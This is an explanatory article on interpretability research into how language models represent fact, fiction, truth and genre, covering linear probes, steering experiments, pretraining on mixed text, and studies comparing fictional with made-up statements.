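# How language models represent whether a conversation is factual, fictional or playful

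## What it means for a model to treat a conversation as fact or fiction

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. That text includes encyclopedias and newspapers, but also novels, jokes and forum chatter, and a chatbot can produce any of these when a user asks. *Conversational mode* is whether the parties to a conversation are reporting on the real world or are inventing, pretending or joking. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, want to know whether a model represents this mode internally. Most existing experiments examine related features, such as whether a statement is true, whether a name is familiar or which character the model is playing. Applying their results to conversational mode requires further argument.

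Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard and Google, illustrated the idea in a lecture at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study on 8 November 2023. When a user asks a chatbot who the president of the United States is, she said, the system will often register that the conversation is factual. If the user then asks to hear everything about unicorns, the system complies, but by her account it now registers a conversation in "fiction land". She wanted users to know about that change, and wished for a warning sign, like those on a car's dashboard, that would read "I just flipped from fact to fiction."

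The examples of the president and the unicorns come from Coconote's *Lecture Notes*, an automatic transcript that misspells the name of the institute, so its wording may not be exact. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist's account of the same lecture, confirms the substance with slightly different examples, contrasting news or politics with unicorns or dragons. The Harvard Crimson (2023) also covered the talk and reported the proposal for a dashboard, but did not mention the unicorns.

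Viégas offered no experiment for this claim, though she did describe experiments on how wealthy a model takes its user to be. Her published work is more cautious than the lecture. Six months earlier, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, had proposed that a network contains a model of itself (the System Model) and a model of the person it is talking to (the User Model). "Perhaps", they wrote, a simple feature of the System Model marks the difference between fiction and newspaper writing. They called the whole argument "tentative and untested" and said they had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system. The revised version, *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), cites progress in reading and controlling other internal features, including work from their own laboratory, but its sentence about fiction still begins with "Perhaps".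 *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes the laboratory's prototype as displaying the age, gender, race and income that a model attributes to its user, and mentions no gauge for fact and fiction.

What the model is supposed to represent has also changed from one statement to the next. In the lecture, Viégas introduced the unicorns while talking about "internal models of truthfulness". The 2023 essay contrasts a system that is simulating a character in a book with one that is writing in a newspaper, which adds role and genre. By 2025 the wording was "fiction or nonfiction mode". A network could represent any one of these without the others, so an experimenter has to decide which one to look for.

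### Topic, genre, truth and stance

The request about the president and the request about unicorns seem to differ in several respects at once. Other requests pull those respects apart.

| What the user writes | Topic | Genre of a suitable reply | What the reply must be faithful to | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of the United States? | Real | Short factual answer | The world | Sincere |
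| Where did medieval writers say unicorns live? | Unreal | Encyclopedia entry | The world, here the written record | Sincere |
| Tell me a bedtime story about a unicorn. | Unreal | Fairy tale | The story so far | Pretending |
| Write a sketch in which the president misses a train. | Real | Comedy | The story so far | Pretending |
| Sorry I'm late, my unicorn had a flat tyre. | Unreal | Casual chat | Nothing literal | Joking |

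Viégas's two requests differ most visibly in topic, but topic is weak evidence of whether a conversation is factual or fictional. The question about medieval writers is a factual question about an unreal animal, and it has right and wrong answers. The traveller Felix Fabri, for example, claimed to have seen a unicorn in Sinai, but a reply that named Peru would be a historical error. Viégas's own request, to hear everything about unicorns, can also be answered well with facts alone, most naturally with an account of the legend and its origins. If a model did register "fiction" at that point, it might be responding only to the animal. The sketch about the president sets a real office in an invented scene, so a detector of unreal topics would not identify it as fiction.

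Genre is the conventional kind of text that a reply belongs to, such as a news report or a fairy tale. Genres have typical marks, so a reader who sees "once upon a time" can usually guess what kind of text will follow. But these marks don't define fiction. Philosophers have looked for a feature of style or syntax that only fiction has, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) there seems to be none, because writers of fiction and nonfiction can mimic any feature proposed. A novel can have footnotes, for example. The best candidate was free indirect discourse, in which a third-person narrator adopts a character's view of events, but journalists use it too. Genre can also mislead readers about whether a text is true. In 1980 the *Washington Post* printed "Jimmy's World", a report by Janet Cooke that won a Pulitzer Prize, which she returned because she had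 made up much of the content. The text had the form of news, and Cooke presented it as news. A system that judged by form would have classified it as fact, and would have been right in the sense that Cooke was making claims about the world, even though those claims were false.

Falsehood and fiction are different, although people contrast both with "fact" in everyday speech. Ctesias, a Greek physician at the Persian court, wrongly described one-horned wild asses living in India, but he was writing what he took to be natural history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a converse case from the philosopher Gregory Currie, in which a historical novelist makes up scenes about real people that by chance match what happened. Every sentence in the book is true, but it is still a novel. A test that measured only whether statements are true would misclassify both works.

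Statements about fiction can also be right or wrong. "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" is false as a claim about real detectives, but it is the right answer in a quiz, where "Sherlock Holmes was a plodding policeman" would be wrong. A common proposal is that the quiz answer is short for "*In the Holmes stories*, Holmes was a brilliant detective", which is true without any pretence because anyone can check the stories. The question about medieval writers already includes such a prefix ("did medieval writers say"), so it belongs with the factual questions. Many real requests leave the prefix out. A child who asks what unicorns eat may want the lore, or may believe that unicorns are real, in which case an answer drawn from the lore could deceive her.

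That leaves the speaker's stance, meaning whether someone speaks sincerely, in pretence or as a joke. The philosopher John Searle held that authors of fiction *pretend* to assert things, with no aim to deceive, and that a text is fiction because of the author's intention, not because of any property of the text. But people also pretend to assert things when they mimic someone or speak ironically, and a newspaper column full of irony is not fiction, so joking and storytelling need separate treatment. Many novels also contain sentences that their authors seem to mean in earnest. Searle himself cited the opening of *Anna Karenina*. His theory can therefore, at best, classify passages but not whole works. Conversations can be mixed in the same way. For example, a user who is halfway through a story about a unicorn may stop to ask whether narwhals really have tusks.

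Kendall Walton moved the emphasis from authors to readers. In his view, a text is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe, in which readers imagine that things are as the text describes. The underlying distinction between serious talk and playful pretence seems to be very old. The handbook article *Fictional vs. Factual Narration* claims that all human communities appear to make it, even though not all of them produce fictional narratives.

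Conversational mode is closest to stance. Searle's criterion is hard to apply to a chatbot because it is unclear whether a language model has the kind of intentions the criterion requires. Walton's version is easier to apply because one can ask, without first deciding what the model intends, whether the user is supposed to believe the sentences or imagine what they describe. The empirical question is then whether something inside the model varies with the answer.

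### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word like *president* is often a single token, while *unicorns* may be split into two or more. For each token, each layer of the network computes an activation, a list of usually several thousand numbers. Viégas described these lists as positions in a space with very many dimensions. Positions close together represent similar things, and directions can also have meaning. For example, the step from Rome to Italy is roughly the same as the step from Paris to France.

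In a transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, the layers share a running activation that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update to what was there:

x (after the layer) = x (before the layer) + update

Some of the updates bring in information from earlier tokens. By the end of the unicorn request, the residual stream at the last token can therefore carry information about the word *unicorns*, the request for "everything", and the earlier question about the president. It would take an experiment to establish whether it also carries something that corresponds to a change of mode.

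### What a linear probe can find

The usual instrument for such an experiment is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from activations. To build one for the president and unicorn case, the researcher collects many conversations, labels each as factual (0) or fictional (1), runs them through the model and records the activation x at a chosen layer and token. The probe then computes

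p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and w·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b shifts the total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88 and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the conversations labelled fictional and low for the others. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations that were not used in training. The points where p equals 0.5 form a flat surface that divides the space in two, and w is the direction at right angles to it. Viégas gave the same picture for wealth, saying that she has found a direction if a plane puts rich things on one side and poor things on the other.

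What a probe appears to detect depends on the examples, as a toy case shows. Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, the first being 1 when the text mentions a mythical animal and the second being 1 when the user has asked for something made up. The president question is then (0, 0) and the bedtime story about a unicorn is (1, 1). A probe with w = (4, 0) and b = −2 gives the president question 0.12 and the story 0.88. A probe with w = (0, 4) and the same b gives the same results, so these examples can't distinguish the two. The question about medieval writers is (1, 0), and there the first probe, which uses the topic, gives 0.88, while the second, which uses the request, gives 0.12. The topic is a confound here, a property that varies together with the one under study, and only a test that separates topic from mode will reveal it.

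Viégas's laboratory faced the same problem with wealth, and the lecture described how it was tested. When a user mentions owning a Rolls-Royce, a reading of "wealthy" might describe the user or might reflect the name of an expensive brand. The researchers gave the model sentences in which the user owned a car, changed the brand from cheap to expensive, and measured the user's predicted status, which rose with the price of the car. When the same cars belonged to a friend of somebody called George, the prediction did not change. When they belonged to the user's father, it rose again, though the model predicted a lower status for the user than for the father. The brand name alone cannot explain this pattern. The lecture showed the result as a graph without figures for its reliability, and the experiment measured social and economic status, not whether the conversation was factual, fictional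 or playful. The same design would work equally well for that question, by keeping the unicorns in the text and varying whether the user presents them as fact, fiction or play.

### Presence and use

Even a probe that passes such a test shows only that the activations contain information about the mode, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The researcher chose the labels and a fitting procedure found w, so the language model itself may contain nothing that computes w·x. The information could be a by-product of the model's processing that has no effect on its output.

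This is a practical concern with language models because the residual stream has to carry the content of the prompt forward, and many facts about the prompt can be recovered from it whether or not they affect the reply. In the toy case, a probe could read the first number perfectly even if the later layers used only the second to determine whether the model writes a story or an encyclopedia entry.

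Researchers usually test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which means changing the activations along that direction while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. For instance, they might replace the activation x with x + αw, where w is the direction and α sets the strength of the push. If a push towards "fiction" during the question about medieval writers made the model invent a tale instead of answering, that would show that the direction affects the model's output. A push the other way during the bedtime story should produce something drier.

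Viégas described one such intervention, again on status, in which a student asked Llama 2, a model from Meta, how to travel from Boston to Hawaii. According to Coconote, the model offered direct and indirect flights when the user's status was set to the middle, but answered that no direct flights existed when the status was turned down. Harvard Magazine reports the same false answer. This is a single prompt, however, and a strong intervention can put a network into states that ordinary text would never produce. A change in output shows that a direction can influence the reply, but to show that it normally does, researchers also need to remove or reverse the signal in ordinary conversations and check that the behaviour changes as expected while unrelated behaviour stays the same.

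Probing and steering along w both start from a property that the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, often many thousands. Researchers call these directions features. Each feature is active on only a small share of inputs, and people work out what it might represent by reading the passages that activate it most. On the unicorn request, one feature might respond to mythical animals and another to encyclopedic prose, while a third, the most relevant here, might become active only when a user asks for something invented. That interpretation would still be a guess based on examples, and if most of the examples happened to be fairy tales, "fiction" and "fairy-tale vocabulary" would fit them equally well. A researcher can test the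 guess with the same kinds of sentence that separate the two toy probes, then steer along the feature to see whether the reply changes.

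## Why training on mixed text leads a model to infer genre

The mixed text that a language model learns from usually has no labels showing which documents are novels and which are encyclopedia entries. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model only predicts the next token. Inferring the kind of document helps it do this, because the same words continue differently in different kinds of document.

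### How the same words continue

At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the average loss falls.

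After the words "The unicorn", the next word might be "laughed" in a fairy tale but is more likely to be "is" in an encyclopedia. A model that ignored genre would have to spread its probability over both words in both documents. It could lower its loss by using earlier text, perhaps a title or a line of dialogue, to tell the genres apart and give more probability to the right word.

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model on text in which each passage began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. The model continued the same words very differently depending on the code. Given "A knife" and the code for horror, it wrote about a scream and a spider. With the code for reviews, it continued "is a tool and this one does the job well". It continued "Anarchism is" with a definition under the Wikipedia code and with political advocacy under the code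 for books.

Telling a model where a text comes from can also affect how well it handles facts. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out that web pages about Tim Cook include both biographies and memes ("Tim doesn't cook anymore"). They put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of pretraining. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then matched the average test scores of a standard model trained on 50% more text. Naming a source in the prompt also changed the model's answers. On one set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences may be noise.

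In both experiments the researchers supplied the source, which an ordinary model has to infer. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study with artificial grammars, describes a model trained without labels as implicitly estimating which hidden grammar produced the text and predicting accordingly. In that study, models trained with labels were worse at this estimate when the prompt was short.

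### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how a reader should revise a guess about genre as the words come in. In odds form it is

odds of fiction after a clue = odds before × (probability of the clue in fiction ÷ probability of the clue in non-fiction)

Suppose, for illustration, that one document in ten is fiction, that the word "unicorn" is 20 times as likely to appear in fiction as in non-fiction, and that the phrase "in medieval bestiaries" is 10 times as likely to follow "unicorn" in non-fiction as in fiction.

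| Text so far | Odds of fiction | Probability of fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11 | 0.10 |
| "unicorn" | 0.11 × 20 = 2.22 | 0.69 |
| "unicorn in medieval bestiaries" | 2.22 ÷ 10 = 0.22 | 0.18 |

The last column is the odds divided by one plus the odds. To predict the next word, the reader weights each genre's forecast by the probability of that genre:

P(word) = P(fiction) × P(word in fiction) + P(non-fiction) × P(word in non-fiction)

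Suppose "laughed" has a probability of 0.05 as the next word in fiction and 0.001 in non-fiction. With a starting guess of 0.10 that the document is fiction, the reader gives "laughed" a probability of about 0.006. This rises to 0.035 after "unicorn" and drops back to 0.010 after the bestiaries. If the document is a fairy tale and "laughed" comes right after "unicorn", the loss is 5.1 for a reader who kept the starting guess, 3.4 for one who updated it, and 3.0 for one who knew all along that it was a fairy tale.

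The remaining gap, from 3.4 to 3.0, comes from uncertainty about the genre. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives this split for a simplified case, in which each document draws its words at random from one of a fixed number of hidden topics. The average loss is the lowest loss that a reader who knew the topic could achieve, plus an extra loss from not knowing it. This extra loss shrinks exponentially as the document goes on, so a few words can be enough to identify the topic when the topics are distinct.

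If real models behave like this, the example offers one possible origin for the "fiction land" that Viégas described. The word "unicorn" alone raises the estimated probability of fiction above one half, even if the user hasn't asked for a story, because unicorns appear mostly in stories. The guess should then be easy to reverse, as the bestiaries reverse it here.

This argument shows only that tracking genre is useful, and a model might get much of the benefit some other way. Cagnetta and Christensen also describe a predictor that stores no topics. It counts how often each word has appeared in the document so far, adds one to each count, and turns the results into probabilities. When they trained small transformers on data with 32 topics, the models learned to identify the topic. With 8,192 topics and the same number of documents, the models behaved like the word counter. More training data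 eventually favours stored topics, but we can't tell from a low loss alone which method a model uses.

Next-token prediction rewards inferring many things besides genre. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 categories by topic and 24 by format, which covers a page's style, intent and venue. Topic and format often vary together in ordinary text, and both help predict the next word, so training pushes a model to track both. It pushes less strongly towards tracking stance. For example, the fact that Janet Cooke had invented her news report would have been little help in predicting its next word.

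Researchers can read genre from a trained model's activations. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on activations from the language model Mistral-7B. The best classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.98 when sorting generated passages into five types, such as narrative, explanation and code. The best score was 0.71 on real web pages sorted into eight types. Classifiers trained on activations from a copy of the network with random weights did worse, which suggests that the model's training contributed to the result. The result doesn't show whether the model separates fiction from fact, because a narrative can be true and the researchers did not hold topic constant.

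### In-context learning as inference about hidden variables

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Given a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". According to an influential explanation, in-context learning is the same kind of inference as the guess about the unicorn.

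Xie, Liang and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assumed that each training document has a hidden "concept" that shapes all its sentences, as the format of a Wikipedia biography leads from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that learns to infer a document's concept can then infer what the examples in a prompt have in common. They proved that this works under certain assumptions, and tested it on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt. When they trained a model on text from only one concept, extra examples no longer helped, so the mixture was essential in this setting. The models also failed on prompts built from concepts absent from their training.

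Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, took the idea to a real chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it whether it would say certain statements, and filled the prompt with up to 128 earlier answers in the manner of a particular persona, for example a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also steered the model by adding a persona direction to its activations. Their formula for the odds that the model answers as the persona would is

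log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the model's starting inclination, N is the number of examples in the prompt and m is the strength of the steering. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's behaviour. The formula is Bayes' rule again, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, but α makes each further example count for less than the one before. Converted into probabilities, the formula predicts a slow start, a sudden switch and then a plateau. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual answers. It also predicted well how many examples the switch would take.

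This supports the view that a prompt acts as evidence about a hidden variable, and that steering acts like a change in the starting odds. In these experiments, the hidden variable was a persona or, in one test, a scrambled set of labels for the mood of financial news. Bigelow and colleagues did not vary genre, and they considered only choices between two alternatives, whereas a conversation can be factual, fictional or playful. The formula describes average behaviour, so a good fit does not prove that the network computes these odds internally. Researchers could still test the idea on genre. If a model treats fiction as a hidden variable, steering it towards "fiction" should reduce the number of fairy-tale sentences it needs before it continues in that style.

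### A model trained with and without novels

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) studied fiction by varying a model's training data. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT predicts hidden words in a passage, a task similar to next-token prediction except that the model also uses the text after the missing word. Roland and So trained two versions from scratch on 2 billion words each. The Wiki Model was trained only on Wikipedia, while the Full Model was trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels, many of them romance and fantasy.

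In their first experiment, the researchers hid words one at a time in Wikipedia passages that neither model had seen. The Wiki Model predicted 65% of the hidden words correctly and the Full Model 63%. The Full Model did better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "could", "know" and "something", but especially badly on some first names, such as "michelle" and "ronnie". Roland and So take this to mean that training on novels teaches a model to keep track of people within a text, which predicting pronouns requires, while names in Wikipedia usually refer to people outside the text.

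In the second experiment, they had each model generate text by repeatedly hiding and refilling random words, then examined fifty sentences. About half of the Wiki Model's sentences sounded to them like a "gentleman scientist" writing about state policy or nature, and the rest like a database of popular culture, with chart positions and hockey fixtures. About half of the Full Model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions.

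On novels that neither model had seen, the Wiki Model correctly predicted 54% of the hidden words and the Full Model 66%. Adding novels to the training data therefore raised accuracy by 12 points on fiction and lowered it by 2 on Wikipedia, and that small drop may be partly due to the Full Model being trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text. This is roughly what one would expect if the Full Model adjusted its predictions to the kind of text it was given. If it had blended the two styles everywhere, its accuracy on Wikipedia should have dropped more.

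The evidence for that reading is indirect, because Roland and So did not probe the activations for genre, and the words around a hidden word may be enough to predict it without any representation of the whole document. BERT is also small and old by current standards, and it was not a chatbot. The fifty sentences are a small sample that the researchers sorted by their own judgement. The study does establish that fiction in the training data changes which words a model predicts, and that the change is greatest where characters talk, perceive and guess at each other's intentions.

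### How a truth direction could arise

A similar argument may explain why models separate true statements from false ones. Researchers have found truth directions in many models, even though the models were trained only to predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that these directions arise because true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to go on to write that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

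Evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event had happened. They labelled about 2.1% of events "certainly false", and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. The labels record whether an event happened according to the article, so a correct report that a strike did not go ahead would count as "false". The result therefore shows that denials cluster in news, which is only modest evidence that errors or lies do too.

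The main evidence comes from a toy model. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In most examples both attributes are correct, and in the others both are random. Whether the first pair is correct therefore tells the model what to expect of the second. If a share ρ of the examples is true, a model that keeps track of truth saves up to

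H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits on the last token. The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A transformer with one layer learned to tell true examples from false ones even when 99% of its training examples were true. It memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training steps, but a linear probe began to separate the two kinds of example only after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism. When the network reads "France, Paris", it combines the attribute it has memorised for France with the one it has just read. If the two match, they largely cancel, leaving a small activation. A later step rescales all activations to the same size, which magnifies whatever else a small activation contains, including the prediction for the next attribute. The model therefore predicts the next attribute more confidently after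 a true pair than after a false one, and the rescaling leaves true and false examples on opposite sides of a plane.

Llama-3-8B, a full-sized language model, behaved as the hypothesis predicts. On simple sentences about which language a person speaks, the correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the model's activations tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that theirs is only one possible mechanism, and that real text contains many kinds of relation and falsehoods far more plausible than random ones.

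The toy model tracks truth, and fiction fits this account awkwardly. A fairy tale contains many sentences that are false of the real world, so one such sentence is evidence that more will follow. But these falsehoods are usually consistent with each other, so a unicorn that is silver on the first page should still be silver on the last. To predict a story well, a model has to make confident predictions about facts that hold only inside it, whereas the toy model's predictions become less confident after any falsehood. Training on stories should therefore reward something more than a single signal for true and false, though the toy model cannot show what form it takes.

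### What chat training adds

After pretraining, a model can continue almost any kind of document. Developers then train it on conversations in which an assistant answers a user, and they reward replies that raters judge helpful and accurate. This training makes the model respond by default as an assistant, which users expect to answer truthfully unless they ask for something else.

The idea of a persona helps explain why such training might carry over from one subject to another. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that the writers of pretraining text fall into truthful and untruthful groups whose writing shares recognisable features, and that a model learns to infer which group it is reading. In support, they found that further training on a set of facts made a model more truthful on topics the training had not covered,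 which would make sense if the training had strengthened a general truthful persona as well as teaching the individual facts. Bigelow and colleagues likewise treat a neutral persona as the chat model's default, which examples in the prompt have to overcome.

In the unicorn example, chat training would lower the starting probability of fiction. Suppose, again for illustration, that it falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The word "unicorn" in a user's question then raises it to only 0.17, so the model should give a factual answer about the legend. A direct request for a bedtime story might be 1,000 times more likely when fiction follows than when it doesn't, which would raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.91. On this account, a well-trained chatbot's response should depend more on what the user asks for than on the mention of a unicorn.

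In chat training, the assistant is also still the speaker when it tells a story, unless the user asks it to speak as someone else. If the user interrupts the story with a sincere question, like the earlier one about narwhals, a good reply is true, and the next paragraph may return to the unicorn. Training on such conversations rewards a model for tracking whether each passage is factual, fictional or playful separately from who is speaking.

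## How models represent real, false, fictional and invented statements

The simplest way to study how models represent fact and fiction is to probe their activations on single sentences outside any conversation, such as "The city of Surat is located in India". Such experiments have tested whether activations distinguish true statements from false ones, familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, and possible events from impossible ones. They have not tested whether models represent a conversation as factual, fictional or playful, because the sentences are plain assertions with no sign that anyone is pretending or joking. They can still show whether models represent fictional statements differently from false ones.

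### The truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a single direction that separates true statements from false ones in Llama 2 models, whatever the topic. Some earlier probes seemed to detect truth but failed on sentences containing "not", so they may have detected something that only correlates with truth in ordinary sentences. Marks and Tegmark therefore used statements so simple that the models very probably knew the answers. Each set had one template and one topic: cities and their countries, Spanish words and their meanings, or which of two numbers is larger. They then added versions with "not" and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

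The negated statements help separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that ending makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the log probability of the sentence was 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe that measured only how expected a sentence was would therefore do well on the plain statements but badly on the negated ones.

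To find where the network holds this information, Marks and Tegmark copied activations from one run of the model into another, a method called patching. They gave a mid-sized Llama 2 model a prompt with two worked examples, followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada, which the model had to label as true or false. They ran the prompt again with Toronto in place of Chicago, then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time. An activation mattered to the answer if copying it made "TRUE" more likely. The activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the end of the prompt, and at the claim's last word and full stop, by which point the model had processed the whole claim.

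They computed the direction itself by subtraction:

truth direction = average activation of true statements − average activation of false statements

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on others with a different topic or structure. In one comparison, they trained one probe only on plain statements about cities and another on both plain and negated statements. The first probe could rely on how closely a city and a country are associated, since Beijing and China appear together in true statements. Among negated statements, close association indicates falsehood, as in "Beijing is not in China", so training on both kinds removes the shortcut. To test for a causal effect, they changed the activations while the model ran, which made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions found by subtracting the average activation for false statements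 from the average for true ones transferred as well as those from other probes and had more influence on the output.

How the models represented truth also depended on their size. In the mid-sized model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on the first set would label true statements in the second as false and false ones as true. In the largest model, the two sets shared a direction. This is good evidence that larger models represent something more general than the wording of a sentence. But Marks and Tegmark limited "truth" to plain factual claims and did not design their factual datasets to test fiction.

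### Fictional places and made-up names

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Fictional statements come from existing stories and invented languages, for example "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which refers to the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Synthetic statements contain names that a program made up, for example "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Bikini Bottom probably appears many times in a model's training data, but Norminsk should not appear at all, because the researchers checked the synthetic names against databases and the web.

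The statements cover three domains, and about half of them contain "not".

| Number of statements | City locations | Medical treatments | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2,768 | 2,961 | 2,469 |
| False | 2,732 | 2,942 | 2,531 |
| Fictional | 700 | 804 | 2,448 |
| Synthetic | 1,752 | 1,000 | 3,500 |

The fictional words come from Roald Dahl's children's books ("Snozzberry is a type of a berry") and from Dothraki and Na'vi, languages invented for TV and film. As a control, the researchers added noise, which consists of random numbers with the same averages and spread as real activations but no meaning.

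The method works by changing what counts as true:

1. Run every statement through a language model and record the activations at the layer where true statements separate best from the rest.
2. Train a probe to put true statements on one side and everything else (false, fictional, synthetic and noise) on the other.
3. Relabel one group, for example by counting all the fictional statements as true, and train a second probe on the same activations.
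4. Apply both probes to true statements that neither saw in training, and count how often their verdicts differ.

The language model and its activations stay fixed, so only the probe's classifications can change. How many change depends on where the relabelled statements lie in relation to the others. Suppose, as in the earlier toy case, that an activation had only two numbers, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and fictional ones at (0, 5). A probe with w = (4, −2) and b = 0 gives them totals of 4, −4 and −10, so it classifies only the true statements as true. Changing w to (4, 2) raises the fictional total to 10 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the probe now classifies fiction as true and still classifies every real statement as before. If the relabelled statements lay among the false ones instead, no flat boundary could separate the two groups, and the best compromise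 might also misclassify some true statements.

In the 2025 version, which covered sixteen open models, made-up ("synthetic") names affected the probe far more than fictional ones did. Counting synthetic words as true changed the probe's classification of 40.6% of the true word definitions. The researchers report 8.2% for fictional words, though the counts in their table give 9.0%. For medicine, the figures were 12.2% for synthetic names and 1.3% for fictional ones, and for cities they were 4.8% and 1.1%. Dies and colleagues concluded that stability depends more on familiarity than on the form of a sentence. In their account, a model's training data includes enough about Gotham City for the model to represent it consistently as outside the factual world, whereas a sentence about the synthetic city Norminsk resembles a fact the model wasn't trained on.

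A later version, which tests 21 models of roughly 3 to 73 billion parameters, does not support so large a gap. It also adds a second synthetic set, whose names imitate the spelling of fictional names. The next table shows the percentage of true statements that the first probe accepted and the second rejected. Dies and colleagues call these *retractions* and treat them as a stronger sign of instability than changes in the other direction, which correct a mistake by the first probe.

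| Group counted as true | Cities, 2025 | Cities, later | Medicine, 2025 | Medicine, later | Words, 2025 | Words, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.1 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 32.7 | 4.1 |
| Synthetic, spelled like fiction | – | 0.9 | – | 2.8 | – | 4.7 |
| Fictional | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Noise | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The 32.7% for synthetic words has dropped to 4.1%, which is level with fiction and close to noise. For cities, fiction now causes about three times as many retractions as made-up names, reversing the earlier order. Made-up names still cause clearly more retractions than fiction only in medicine, where random numbers cause just as many. Counting changes in both directions supports the original claim better, at least for words, where the later counts give 15.0% for the first synthetic set and 12.3% for fiction. That gap is still much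 smaller than the one between 40.6% and 9.0%.

### A category of fiction, or only familiarity

The best evidence that models represent fictional statements separately from true and false ones comes from the activations before any relabelling. Dies and colleagues measured how far the activation values for one group of statements would have to shift to match those for another. For cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false ones, 0.58 for synthetic ones and 2.28 for fictional ones, such as statements about Bikini Bottom. The other two domains showed the same order.

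But a group can be easy to separate for many reasons. Random noise was 1.37 from the true city statements, which doesn't imply that models have a category for random numbers. Relabelling the noise also caused few retractions, so a low count shows only that a probe can include the group with little change.

Spelling is one possible reason. Dies and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent letters and found nearly the same pattern in true, false and synthetic statements, but a different one in fictional statements. The difference was greatest for words and smallest for cities, but they point out that cities had the largest separation in the activations, so spelling cannot be the whole explanation. Spelling may still have made fiction easier to relabel in the 2025 version, because a second probe could have identified fictional names partly by their spelling. That would become harder once the data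 also contained made-up names spelled the same way. The researchers later added such names, and retractions for fiction rose in two of the three domains and barely changed in the third. They also changed the set of models, however, so the cause is uncertain.

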